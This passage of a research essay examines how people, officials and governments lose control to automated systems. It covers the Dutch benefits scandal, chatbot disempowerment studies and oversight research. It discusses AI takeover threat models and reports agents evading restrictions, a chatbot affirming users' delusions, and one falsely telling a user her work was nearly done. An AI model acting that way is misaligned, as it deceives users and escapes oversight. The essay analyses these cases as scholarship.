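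- *Disenfranchisement* occurs when humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

Bales mostly sets aside how bad each form would be, but the four arguments suggest some answers. Pettit's view gives the most direct reason to object to domination. Lazar's requirement adds another, since people who cannot check whether a power over them is legitimate cannot rule out domination. Even a pure instrumentalist, who needs none of the four arguments, would condemn incapacitation, because people who cannot feed themselves are not getting more of what they want.

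The main reasons to object to disenfranchisement are the value of self-government and Danaher's premise about participation. But these reasons don't match the concept exactly, because Bales's term applies to the whole species. If one dictator used AI to rule everybody else, humanity would still shape civilisation through that one person, so Bales would not call this disenfranchisement, even though almost everyone would have lost their political agency. Bales also imagines people who govern themselves well on Earth while AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the galaxy. This counts as disenfranchisement, though it is unclear how much these people would have to complain about.

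Bales considers how likely such losses are only in the case of takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. AI systems could gain power without people losing it, because the power to achieve things is different from power over others. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gains the first kind without taking anything from anyone. The case for radical disempowerment therefore needs further claims, most importantly that some systems will have goals so broad that they never have enough resources. To disempower people by controlling them, the systems must also be strong enough to do so while still having some use for human labour or some reason to fear human resistance. And they must usually find force more effective than trade.

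Bales concluded in 2024 that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment, that the arguments for expecting such empowerment are speculative, and that the matter is unsettled. OpenAI's agents have since got around their restrictions and broken into other systems. That incident is evidence that agents can evade restraint, but we can infer little from it about whether they will have unlimited ambitions. Bales's conclusion also does not cover gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step without any system seizing it.

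### When more human control is no improvement

One reason to doubt that more control is always better is Nyholm's contrast between self-control, which may be good in itself, and control over other people. Another is safety, which Nyholm illustrates with an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in which a self-driving car obeys every spoken order and a passenger tells it to stop in the middle of a motorway.

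Nyholm suggests that an organisation's control over its own AI can be a form of self-control, as when hospital staff stay in charge of a system that helps them treat patients. If the residents as a group could direct the city's software, this might be self-control too. But a campaign for "human control" could return the budget to the councillors. If the councillors used to repair their friends' streets first, they would gain control and the poor districts would lose some. Bales similarly distinguishes between a cruel dictator losing control of a society and a democracy losing it.

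People also already defer to others. Patients follow their doctors' advice, judges strike down laws that majorities support, and in many countries central bankers set interest rates without asking voters. Few of the residents ever read the old budget, let alone shaped it. Danaher admits that ordinary citizens depend on experts, but regards this as a compromise that people should overcome if they can. He also warns that data-mining may widen the gap between those who understand decisions and those who do not.

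A better reply, at least for courts and central banks, is that judges usually publish their reasons, losing parties can often appeal, and legislators can change a central bank's mandate. These arrangements partly meet both Lazar's requirement and Pettit's. They also weaken the case against automation as such, because a city could set up similar arrangements for its software. Lazar accepts this. Officials can explain a decision by showing the procedure and evidence they used, without anyone having to read their minds, and Lazar thinks algorithmic decisions could meet the same standard.

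### What each side would have to show

Defenders of the city's software would have to show that it does better by a measure the residents accept, not only by one the company chose. They should compare it with a competent council that uses the software for advice, since doing better than councillors who favour their friends may be easy. They would also have to explain what would happen if the company's interests conflicted with the residents', and Pettit would not be satisfied with the answer that this has not happened yet.

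Critics would have to show that residents used to understand or influence the budget more than they do now, and that the software caused the change. They would also have to show that residents themselves would gain the control critics want to restore, and say roughly how much worse the schools and roads could become before that control was no longer worth having.

Critics could avoid most of that last question if good results depended on legitimacy. Lazar believes they do, because illegitimate power is unlikely to be used wisely in the long run. This is an empirical claim, and Lazar gives no evidence for it. Historians could look for evidence in the records of past governments, although five good years in one city would not refute a claim about the long run.

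## How do individuals lose control over decisions about their own lives?

Most adults expect to control their own affairs, such as how to pay the rent, whom to live with and what to write to a friend. They can lose this control when an institution uses software to make or steer decisions about them, as the Dutch tax authority did with parents who claimed childcare benefits. They can also give it up themselves, for example by asking a chatbot whether to leave a partner and then doing whatever it suggests. Unlike the parents, who could not opt out, the chatbot user can stop at any time, at least in principle.

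### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state covers part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study, up to 96% for those on low incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax authority paid in advance, based on parents' own estimates, and checked later. In 2013 it emerged that a criminal gang had recruited people to register as Dutch residents and claim housing and healthcare benefits. Politicians and the public then pressed the tax authority to fight fraud, and it adopted much harsher methods. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, gives this background in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021).

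From April 2013 to November 2019 the benefits office used a "risk classification model" to choose which claims to check. It worked as follows, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament:

1. Staff gave the model thousands of earlier claims that they had found to be correct or incorrect.
2. The model identified features that were more common among the incorrect claims, such as a long distance between home and childcare, and gave each a weight.
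3. Every month, before any money went out, it used these weights to give each claim awaiting a decision a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2.
4. Staff checked the highest-scoring claims by hand, as many as they had time for. They knew neither the score nor the reason for it.

One feature was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and not having it raised the score. (Dual nationals counted as Dutch.) The office dropped this feature for childcare claims in October 2018, when it no longer helped to predict errors. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) concluded in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that using it had been unlawful and discriminatory. Single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented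 among the thousand highest-scoring childcare claims. The Ministerie van Financiën attributed this partly to poorer families receiving the largest benefits, but could not rule out bias.

A family with a high score first noticed that money was late. New claimants sometimes waited months, while existing ones kept getting their old payment without the increase they had asked for. Staff then usually wrote to ask for documents. If the parents did not answer in full, or the office lost their papers, staff could cut or stop the benefit. They were supposed to send a reminder first, but when the benefits office later examined a sample of childcare claims, it found that they had done so in only 71 of the 221 cases without a full reply (*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, 2024).

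Until 2019 the tax authority followed an "all or nothing" rule. Parents who could not prove part of their costs, or their own contribution to them, had to repay the benefit for the whole year, even if they had acted in good faith. Amnesty International found that a missing signature could be enough to trigger repayment. The authority could go back five years, and the Venice Commission mentions cases in which parents had to repay about €30,000 for a single year. Parents who owed more than €3,000 and whom officials had marked as fraudsters were also automatically labelled "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred them from repaying in instalments. Some 25,000 to 35,000 people received this label between 2012 and 2019, and in 94% of cases it was unjustified.

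Parents had the right to object and to appeal, but for years this rarely helped them. Those who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. They could complain only through a call centre, where staff apparently had instructions not to help them. When some parents won in the lower courts, the tax authority appealed to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which upheld the "all or nothing" rule until October 2019. DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) quotes Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, who argues that the law did not require the tax office to demand full repayment or the courts to approve it.

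Nobody knows exactly how many families the affair harmed. Amnesty International reports that by June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. Some had lost their jobs or homes. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the tax authority, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later. A Venice Commission press release (2021) also called the failings serious and systemic, and said they involved all branches of government.

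### What the software did and what people did

Many accounts present the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a story about an algorithm, but the algorithm cannot have selected the woman whose case opens Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022). Chermaine Leysner received a letter from the tax authority in 2012, and the algorithm went into use in April 2013. The letter demanded that she repay her childcare benefits back to 2008, a bill of over €100,000, and the ordeal took nine years of her life.

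The model probably did not select most of the other victims either. According to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, it selected nearly 93,000 claims, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. More than 80,000 people had made these claims, and the state has recognised about 5,500 of them as victims of the affair. Since 19,000 parents had already received compensation by mid-2021, the tax authority must have found most of them in other ways. Some were found by a special anti-fraud team, which assumed that 80% of the people it investigated were "bad". In its best-known case, against a childminding agency, the team stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents and never found any fraud.

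The benefits office also compared how staff had treated 1,200 claims that the model selected and 1,200 that came by other routes. It found no sign that staff had been harsher with the model's selections, and they had phoned those claimants or their childcare providers and landlords somewhat more often. The office was investigating itself, though two outside professors reviewed the work. Its comparison group for rent benefit also turned out to be unsuitable. Even if the result is right, it means only that staff treated both groups about equally harshly.

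The software ranked the claims, which directed scrutiny towards poor and foreign parents. Officials had chosen the features it used, and the ministry admits that they did not think enough about its purpose or its overall results. But people turned small errors into ruinous debts. Legislators passed a law without a workable hardship clause, tax officials read it as strictly as they could, and judges let them. Without the "all or nothing" rule, most families with a high score would have faced only some delay and paperwork. The rule would have ruined people even if there had been no model, as it did Leysner.

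Even the failure to give parents an explanation had little to do with the software. Staff did not know why the model had selected a claim, but they checked it against the legal requirements themselves and could have told parents what was missing.

### Handing over one's own judgement

People can lose control over their own decisions even when no institution decides for them, such as when they ask a chatbot how to live. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study describes a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

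One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, or pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature. It might also draft a public comment for them that does not reflect their views.

This idea is narrower than practical control. A Dutch parent who understood exactly what the tax office was doing, and fought it in keeping with her values, would not be disempowered in this sense, even if she could do little about her debts. The definition also excludes most lost skills. Sharma and colleagues do not count people as disempowered if they have GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars, although they would fail the delegation test because they could no longer take the task back.

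Transcripts seldom reveal what a user values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning the opportunity for a conversation to have these effects. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers also looked for signs that the effects had occurred, such as users saying they regretted a message Claude had written for them.

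| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe potential | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms delusional beliefs or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

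The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential. All the rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. The most common way Claude could distort reality was by agreeing with what users already believed, for instance that their family and colleagues were spying on them.

With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% in those about health or about society and culture. It was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. Sharma and colleagues also tracked four "amplifying factors": treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis. They found both the potential for disempowerment and signs of actual disempowerment more often when these factors were stronger. About one conversation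 in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

None of these figures measures harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor has similar potential to disempower a patient, because the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. Whether the patient loses anything depends on what the doctor does. A user might ask Claude for a script for a difficult phone call, find that it says what they meant, and be glad of the help. But others may regret following its advice and never return to the chat to say so, which is why the researchers think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low. Classifier errors could also make the figures too high or too low. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but it could still rate a moderate case as severe, and such errors matter more because severe cases are so rare.

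In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Users give these ratings before they have lived with the consequences. Someone may like being told that their sister is a narcissist and think differently a year later. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may also reflect a settled wish to defer to someone else.

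### What 51 daily users reported

People who use chatbots every day often say they have gained control over their lives. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily users in New York, Berlin and Singapore in 2025. Participants kept video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. In a dozen cases, a friend or relative joined a further interview. Google funded the study and employs several of the researchers.

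Most participants felt better able to shape their lives, and they described gains in getting tasks done, thinking clearly, handling emotions, dealing with other people, and finding their way through institutions. One participant, whom the researchers call Angela, credited a chatbot with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Another, Rhonda, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her escape a religious cult.

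Participants reported the fewest gains in dealing with institutions, and many felt they had no influence over how AI would affect society. "I can't stop it," one said. Some also feared losing their own abilities. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried he was "getting dumb".

People whose lives were unstable gained the most, such as Angela, who was juggling several jobs and had recently lost a parent. They resemble the vulnerable users among whom Sharma and colleagues found the most disempowerment potential. The two findings are compatible, since someone with little other support may have both the most to gain from a chatbot and the most to lose. Such people may also find it hardest to tell whether the chatbot is helping or harming them.

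Fifty-one committed users cannot represent everyone, and people who found chatbots useless had probably stopped using them before the study began recruiting. Beacock and colleagues also accept that some of the gains may be illusory, or may bring confidence without new skill or material benefit.

### Can people feel in control without being in control?

People can feel in control for a while when they are not. When Leysner opened her letter, she thought, "Don't worry, this is a big mistake," according to *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*. Rhonda thought her presentation was nearly finished. Both found out they were wrong, because a debt or a missing presentation is hard to overlook. Someone who wonders whether they were right to break off a friendship may never get such a clear answer.

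Neither of the two chatbot studies can show how often this happens. Sharma and colleagues seldom knew what users did after the conversations in their transcripts. Beacock and colleagues had users' accounts of their lives, but could not tell how those users would have fared without AI.

A randomised trial could do better. Researchers could recruit 600 people with goals that an outsider can check, such as getting an incorrect bill cancelled or finding a better-paid job, and have them write down their goal and why it matters to them. A random half would use a chatbot for three months and the other half would not, and everyone would regularly rate how much control they feel they have. The researchers would then check who reached their goal, take the chatbot away, and give everyone a similar task.

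If the chatbot users felt more in control but did not reach their goals more often, the feeling was misleading. If they reached their goals more often but did worse than the other group once the chatbot was gone, their control was real but depended on having the chatbot. Keeping the other group from using chatbots would be hard, and three months may be too short for skills to fade.

The trial would also miss people whose goals change. Someone who set out to repair a marriage and ends up leaving it may have come to see the situation clearly, or may have absorbed a chatbot's opinion of their spouse, formed from only one side of the story. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) suggests a way to approach such cases. Participants chatted for a month with an AI companion called Day. In interviews afterward, the researchers revealed in stages how they had programmed Day to steer the conversation,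 and observed how this changed participants' views of who had been in charge.

Researchers could add a similar step to the trial by showing users where the chatbot had steered them and asking whether they still stood by their decision. It would be better to ask before the user moves out, because people tend to defend choices they have already made.

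## Does a person who approves a machine's decision still control it?

When a bank, hospital or benefits office automates a decision, the usual safeguard is a person who must approve the machine's output or can overrule it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets the objectives and reviews the overall results. Staff at the Dutch benefits office were in the loop because they checked every claim the model selected, but this did little to protect the parents.

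Suppose a self-employed baker asks a bank for €15,000 to replace an oven. The bank's software recommends refusal, and a loan officer has to click either "confirm" or "overrule". To have any practical control over the decision, the officer needs:

- *time* to read the file, which the reviewers in the claims office no longer had
- *information* about what the recommendation is based on, and about the baker
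- the *skill* to judge an application without the software
- the *authority* to overrule it and have the decision stand
- a *reason to disagree* when the software is wrong. If overruling means ten minutes of paperwork and blame for any default, while confirming costs nothing, most officers will confirm.

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), oversight works only if errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and the available interventions are effective. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act asks for overseers with competence, training, authority and support.

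### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats have called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, but had no detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being in the loop is not enough for control, because a person may influence only the less important parts of a process, or may have too little information to do more than press a button when a light comes on.

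Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their theory on work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A person whose phobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour needs help doesn't meet the first requirement, and a brainwashed person doesn't meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine and the people around it as one such process, and set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

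The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if the reasons or facts had been different. An image classifier failed this condition when it seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was really detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

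The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The baker's application shows how the conditions work. The software recommends refusal because her income fell for four months. The bank's reason for refusing a loan is that the borrower probably won't repay it, but the baker's income fell because she was in hospital, and she now earns as much as before. If she had lost her customers instead, the bank would want to refuse the loan. If the software recommends refusal in both cases and the officer confirms both, the system is tracking a fall in income, much as the classifier tracked snow. But the condition applies to the software and the officer together, so they can still meet it if the officer phones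 the baker, learns that she was in hospital and overrules the recommendation.

Tracing fails when nobody both understands the software and accepts responsibility for it. Suppose the developers know that the software misjudges people with irregular incomes but assume that loan officers will catch the mistakes. The officer knows she will have to answer for the refusal but believes the software is good at assessing the self-employed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe such a *responsibility gap* between programmers and military commanders. The bank could close the gap by training the officer, or by giving responsibility for refusals to a head of lending who knows the software's limits.

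On this account, nobody has to approve each decision, and approval by an uninformed officer adds no control. If the software reliably tracked the bank's reasons and the head of lending satisfied the tracing condition, the bank could refuse loans automatically and still have meaningful human control.

A system can also be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions. A lender who built software to exclude immigrants could meet them too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also leave open whose reasons count and how responsive a system must be, so a bank and a consumer group could apply the test to the same refusal and disagree about whether it was under human control. If the system tracks only the bank's reasons, the baker gains no control.

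### The ironies of automation

Automation tends to erode the overseer's skill. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes this argument about people who supervise automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers may consider operators unreliable and want to eliminate them, but they still leave operators the tasks they do not know how to automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

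Taking over from a machine requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may have lost this skill. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong, and the operator needs to know the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to step in at once has no time for this.

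Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge calls checking a computer's decisions "an impossible task". The computer decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should determine whether to accept them.

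The loan officer faces a similar problem, but it develops more slowly. If the software handles the clear-cut applications alone, she sees only difficult ones like the baker's and becomes less familiar with the ordinary ones that taught her what a sound application looks like. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied credit lending, considers human judgement indispensable in these ambiguous cases. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) raises the same worry about a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and may become worse at noticing what a draft has left out.

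Bainbridge reported a concern that supervisors at the time were relying on skills they had learned through manual control, which their successors would not have. One remedy is to let operators run the plant themselves for a short part of each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. Another is to build machines that fail obviously instead of gradually. If operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods they can understand and work at a pace they can follow, even if this is less efficient. The "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

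### Do skills really fade?

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI for spotting growths at the end of 2021. It covers 1,443 patients and measures the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

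HMP Global Learning Network reports that the rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. This appears to be the study behind the 6% decline mentioned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The loss is larger than "6%" suggests, because six percentage points is about a fifth of the original rate.

The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the whole drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warns that other factors might have influenced the findings. For example, the doctors' workload could have changed at the same time. There is also some evidence against a loss of skill. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study "a reassuring signal". A tool that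 marks growths the doctor has missed might teach the doctor to recognize them or to rely on the marks.

The Polish centres used image-recognition tools that are now about five years old, and the follow-up was short. The result makes it more credible that Bainbridge's argument applies to doctors, but it is weak evidence about lawyers or loan officers who work with current language models.

### Do people follow the machine too readily?

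Even a skilled officer may go along with the software because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. This can lead to errors of commission, such as confirming the refusal despite a bank statement that shows the baker has recovered, and errors of omission, such as missing a forged payslip because the software did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

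However, people do not always follow a machine's advice more often than a person's. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants assessed teachers. They saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert in the first study (605 participants) or the second (904), as we would expect if people trusted machines too much.

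The second study also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either the algorithm or the expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence". In a third study, 1,345 civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. This study took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

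These results suggest that the overseer's own views matter as much as the source of the advice. They do not show that officials resist bad advice, since people may rely too much on both algorithms and experts. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) similarly found that 124 police officers shown recommendations from a mock algorithm were inclined to trust those that confirmed their own judgement.

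The EU's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers would stop an AI from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe the experiment, which had three stages:

1. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes as a test of work performance. They also received a loan of play money, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back.
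2. The researchers used the results to train software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. A "fair" version ignored both.
3. That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between 12 pairs of applicants, and could earn more by choosing people who had added well or repaid generously. About a third worked alone, a third with the fair version and a third with the generic one. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate.

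The professionals followed both versions about equally often, and neither very closely. Even when the software graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the software.

This weak influence still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair version, this preference disappeared, and with the generic version, they discriminated against women. The fair version did not reduce bias over nationality.

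Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. But they were still poor overseers, because they overruled the software partly to suit their own preferences and did not stop its discrimination. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the software.

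The experiment tested oversight under difficult conditions. The professionals had almost no information about the applicants that the software lacked, and they earned only about €4 to €6. The software also used simple statistical models, far less capable than current AI systems.

More capable systems may be harder to oversee. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports that people struggle to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as systems become more advanced. When an AI outperforms human experts, human involvement tends to make its results less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people judging the output of an AI they know is usually right, and finds that it is hard to give them meaningful help.

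### Who takes the blame?

If a court finds that the bank refused the baker unlawfully, the bank can blame the officer who clicked "confirm". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe is a partial example. According to The Parliament Magazine, the Uber car that hit her had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the impact. Prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking at a phone. But Bainbridge had warned 35 years before the crash that people do not monitor a machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for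 a long time. A company that relies on such monitoring should therefore expect it to fail.

Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine an official who uses software to rank job candidates. She has little time and poor training, and her managers encourage her to use the software for every post, including some for which it is unsuitable. If a rejected candidate asks for an explanation, she can honestly say that using the ranking seemed the best way to be fair and accurate. This should not satisfy the candidate, because the official does not know why the software ranked people as it did, or that it was the wrong tool. Loi and Spielkamp argue that blaming or punishing her would not achieve accountability. The managers and developers, whose choices mattered at least as much, may owe the candidate no explanation.

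The tracing condition suggests a fairer way to assign blame. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash, even if they could no longer drive safely, because they chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise hold that operators must check beforehand whether a system will let them do their duty, and that designers must make this check possible. A loan officer who never asked whether the software suits the self-employed therefore bears some of the blame, but the bank bears most of it if it gave her no way to find out.

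### When does oversight work?

People do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-abuse hotline in the United States, where staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores, even though overruling one could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike the professionals in the EU experiment, they could draw on what the caller had told them. The scoring tool was an older statistical model, but the study is unusual because the cases were real. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks.

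The evidence gives some support to the following conditions:

- *The person decides before seeing the machine's answer.* *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance.
- *Checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch.* According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when this is so, but can otherwise increase it. The experiment with 2,784 people also suggests that correcting a mistake should take little effort.
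- *The person has enough time and the task is not too complex.* *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies in which time pressure and complexity increased over-reliance.
- *The person expects to justify the decision to others.* Such accountability has reduced automation bias in some research, though it is fair only if the person could have decided differently.
- *The person knows something relevant that the machine does not.* The hotline study fits this, but it did not test it separately.

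The case for regular practice rests mainly on Bainbridge's argument and the disputed colonoscopy findings. There is even less evidence for feedback on past decisions. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, but its experiment did not test whether this helps.

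Some of these conditions are expensive to meet. If the loan officer judged every application before seeing the software's recommendation, the software would save her little time. The bank could instead choose one application in ten at random for her to judge this way. She would get regular practice on ordinary applications, and the bank could see where she and the software disagree. To learn which of them was right, the bank would have to grant some of the disputed loans and wait to see who repaid.

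## How do governments lose control over what they do?

A minister works at a distance from the decisions made in her name. She reads summaries of other people's reports, and officials she has never met apply her policies. Governments worked like this long before computers, often well enough. But automation can reduce their practical control in at least four ways: through the advice leaders get, the software that applies their rules, the speed at which they act and the companies they depend on.

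### Advisers who choose what a leader sees

A ruler who can reject any proposal may still have little say over what happens. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, separates *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process information and shape outcomes. The first corresponds to formal authority and the second, roughly, to practical control. Niu argues that rulers tend to keep the first while the second passes to whoever prepares their decisions, and gives three examples from imperial China:

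- At the Qin court, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept silent and some said it was a deer. Zhao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer, and the rest learned not to contradict him.
- Tang emperors wanted to send military orders quickly, so they let court eunuchs carry their documents. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first.
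- In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to keep all power for himself, but no one person could answer so many documents. Secretaries began to attach a draft reply to each one. The emperor could always write his own, but he usually approved theirs.

Niu thinks AI systems can play all three roles. Suppose a transport minister has to decide whether to close a railway line, and 3,000 people have written to her about it. Her department's AI system selects the 20 letters it rates as most relevant, summarises them on two pages and drafts an approval. If she has hinted that she favours closure, the system may also lean that way, because language models tend to agree with their users. The minister can refuse to sign. But to find out whether the summary is fair, she would have to read the letters it left out, and the department bought the system so that she would not have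 to. (Political scientists call the power to choose which options reach a decision-maker agenda control.)

Niu looked for signs of this in ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024, combining a United Nations index of how far each government has put its services online with the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported AI failures. When a country's score rose, the database was less likely to contain any incident from that country the following year. Assuming Niu used the UN's published scale of 0 to 1, a rise of 0.1 went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in that likelihood. Niu suggests that digital administrations may absorb their failures before the public hears of them.

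This is weak evidence. The main result misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and a second test that meets it rests on only six countries. The database also includes companies' failures, which may have little to do with a government's online services. Niu accepts that the data cannot show whether the more digital states hid failures or had fewer of them. The data also contain nothing about what leaders read or how they decided, so they do not test the central claim.

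The case for the Chancellor Trap therefore rests mostly on the history and on a few modern examples. In one, a lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Another is the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which Niu attributes largely to the algorithm, although the tax authority found most of the victims in other ways. The third is Australia's Robodebt scheme, where Niu says automation kept the cabinet from learning about the harm. None of the three involved an AI system choosing what a minister read. Robodebt is also a poor fit because the public complained loudly and early.

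### Rules that become software

The Australian government introduced Robodebt in 2015 to recover benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. Robodebt's software compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their yearly pay in tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, which the yearly figure did not show, so the software divided the year's pay evenly across the fortnights.

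Suppose a student works full time from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. In January she stops working, starts a course and claims a benefit. The figures below are invented, and the real benefit rules were more complicated.

1. She earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$20,800. She then receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13, and correctly reports that she is earning nothing.
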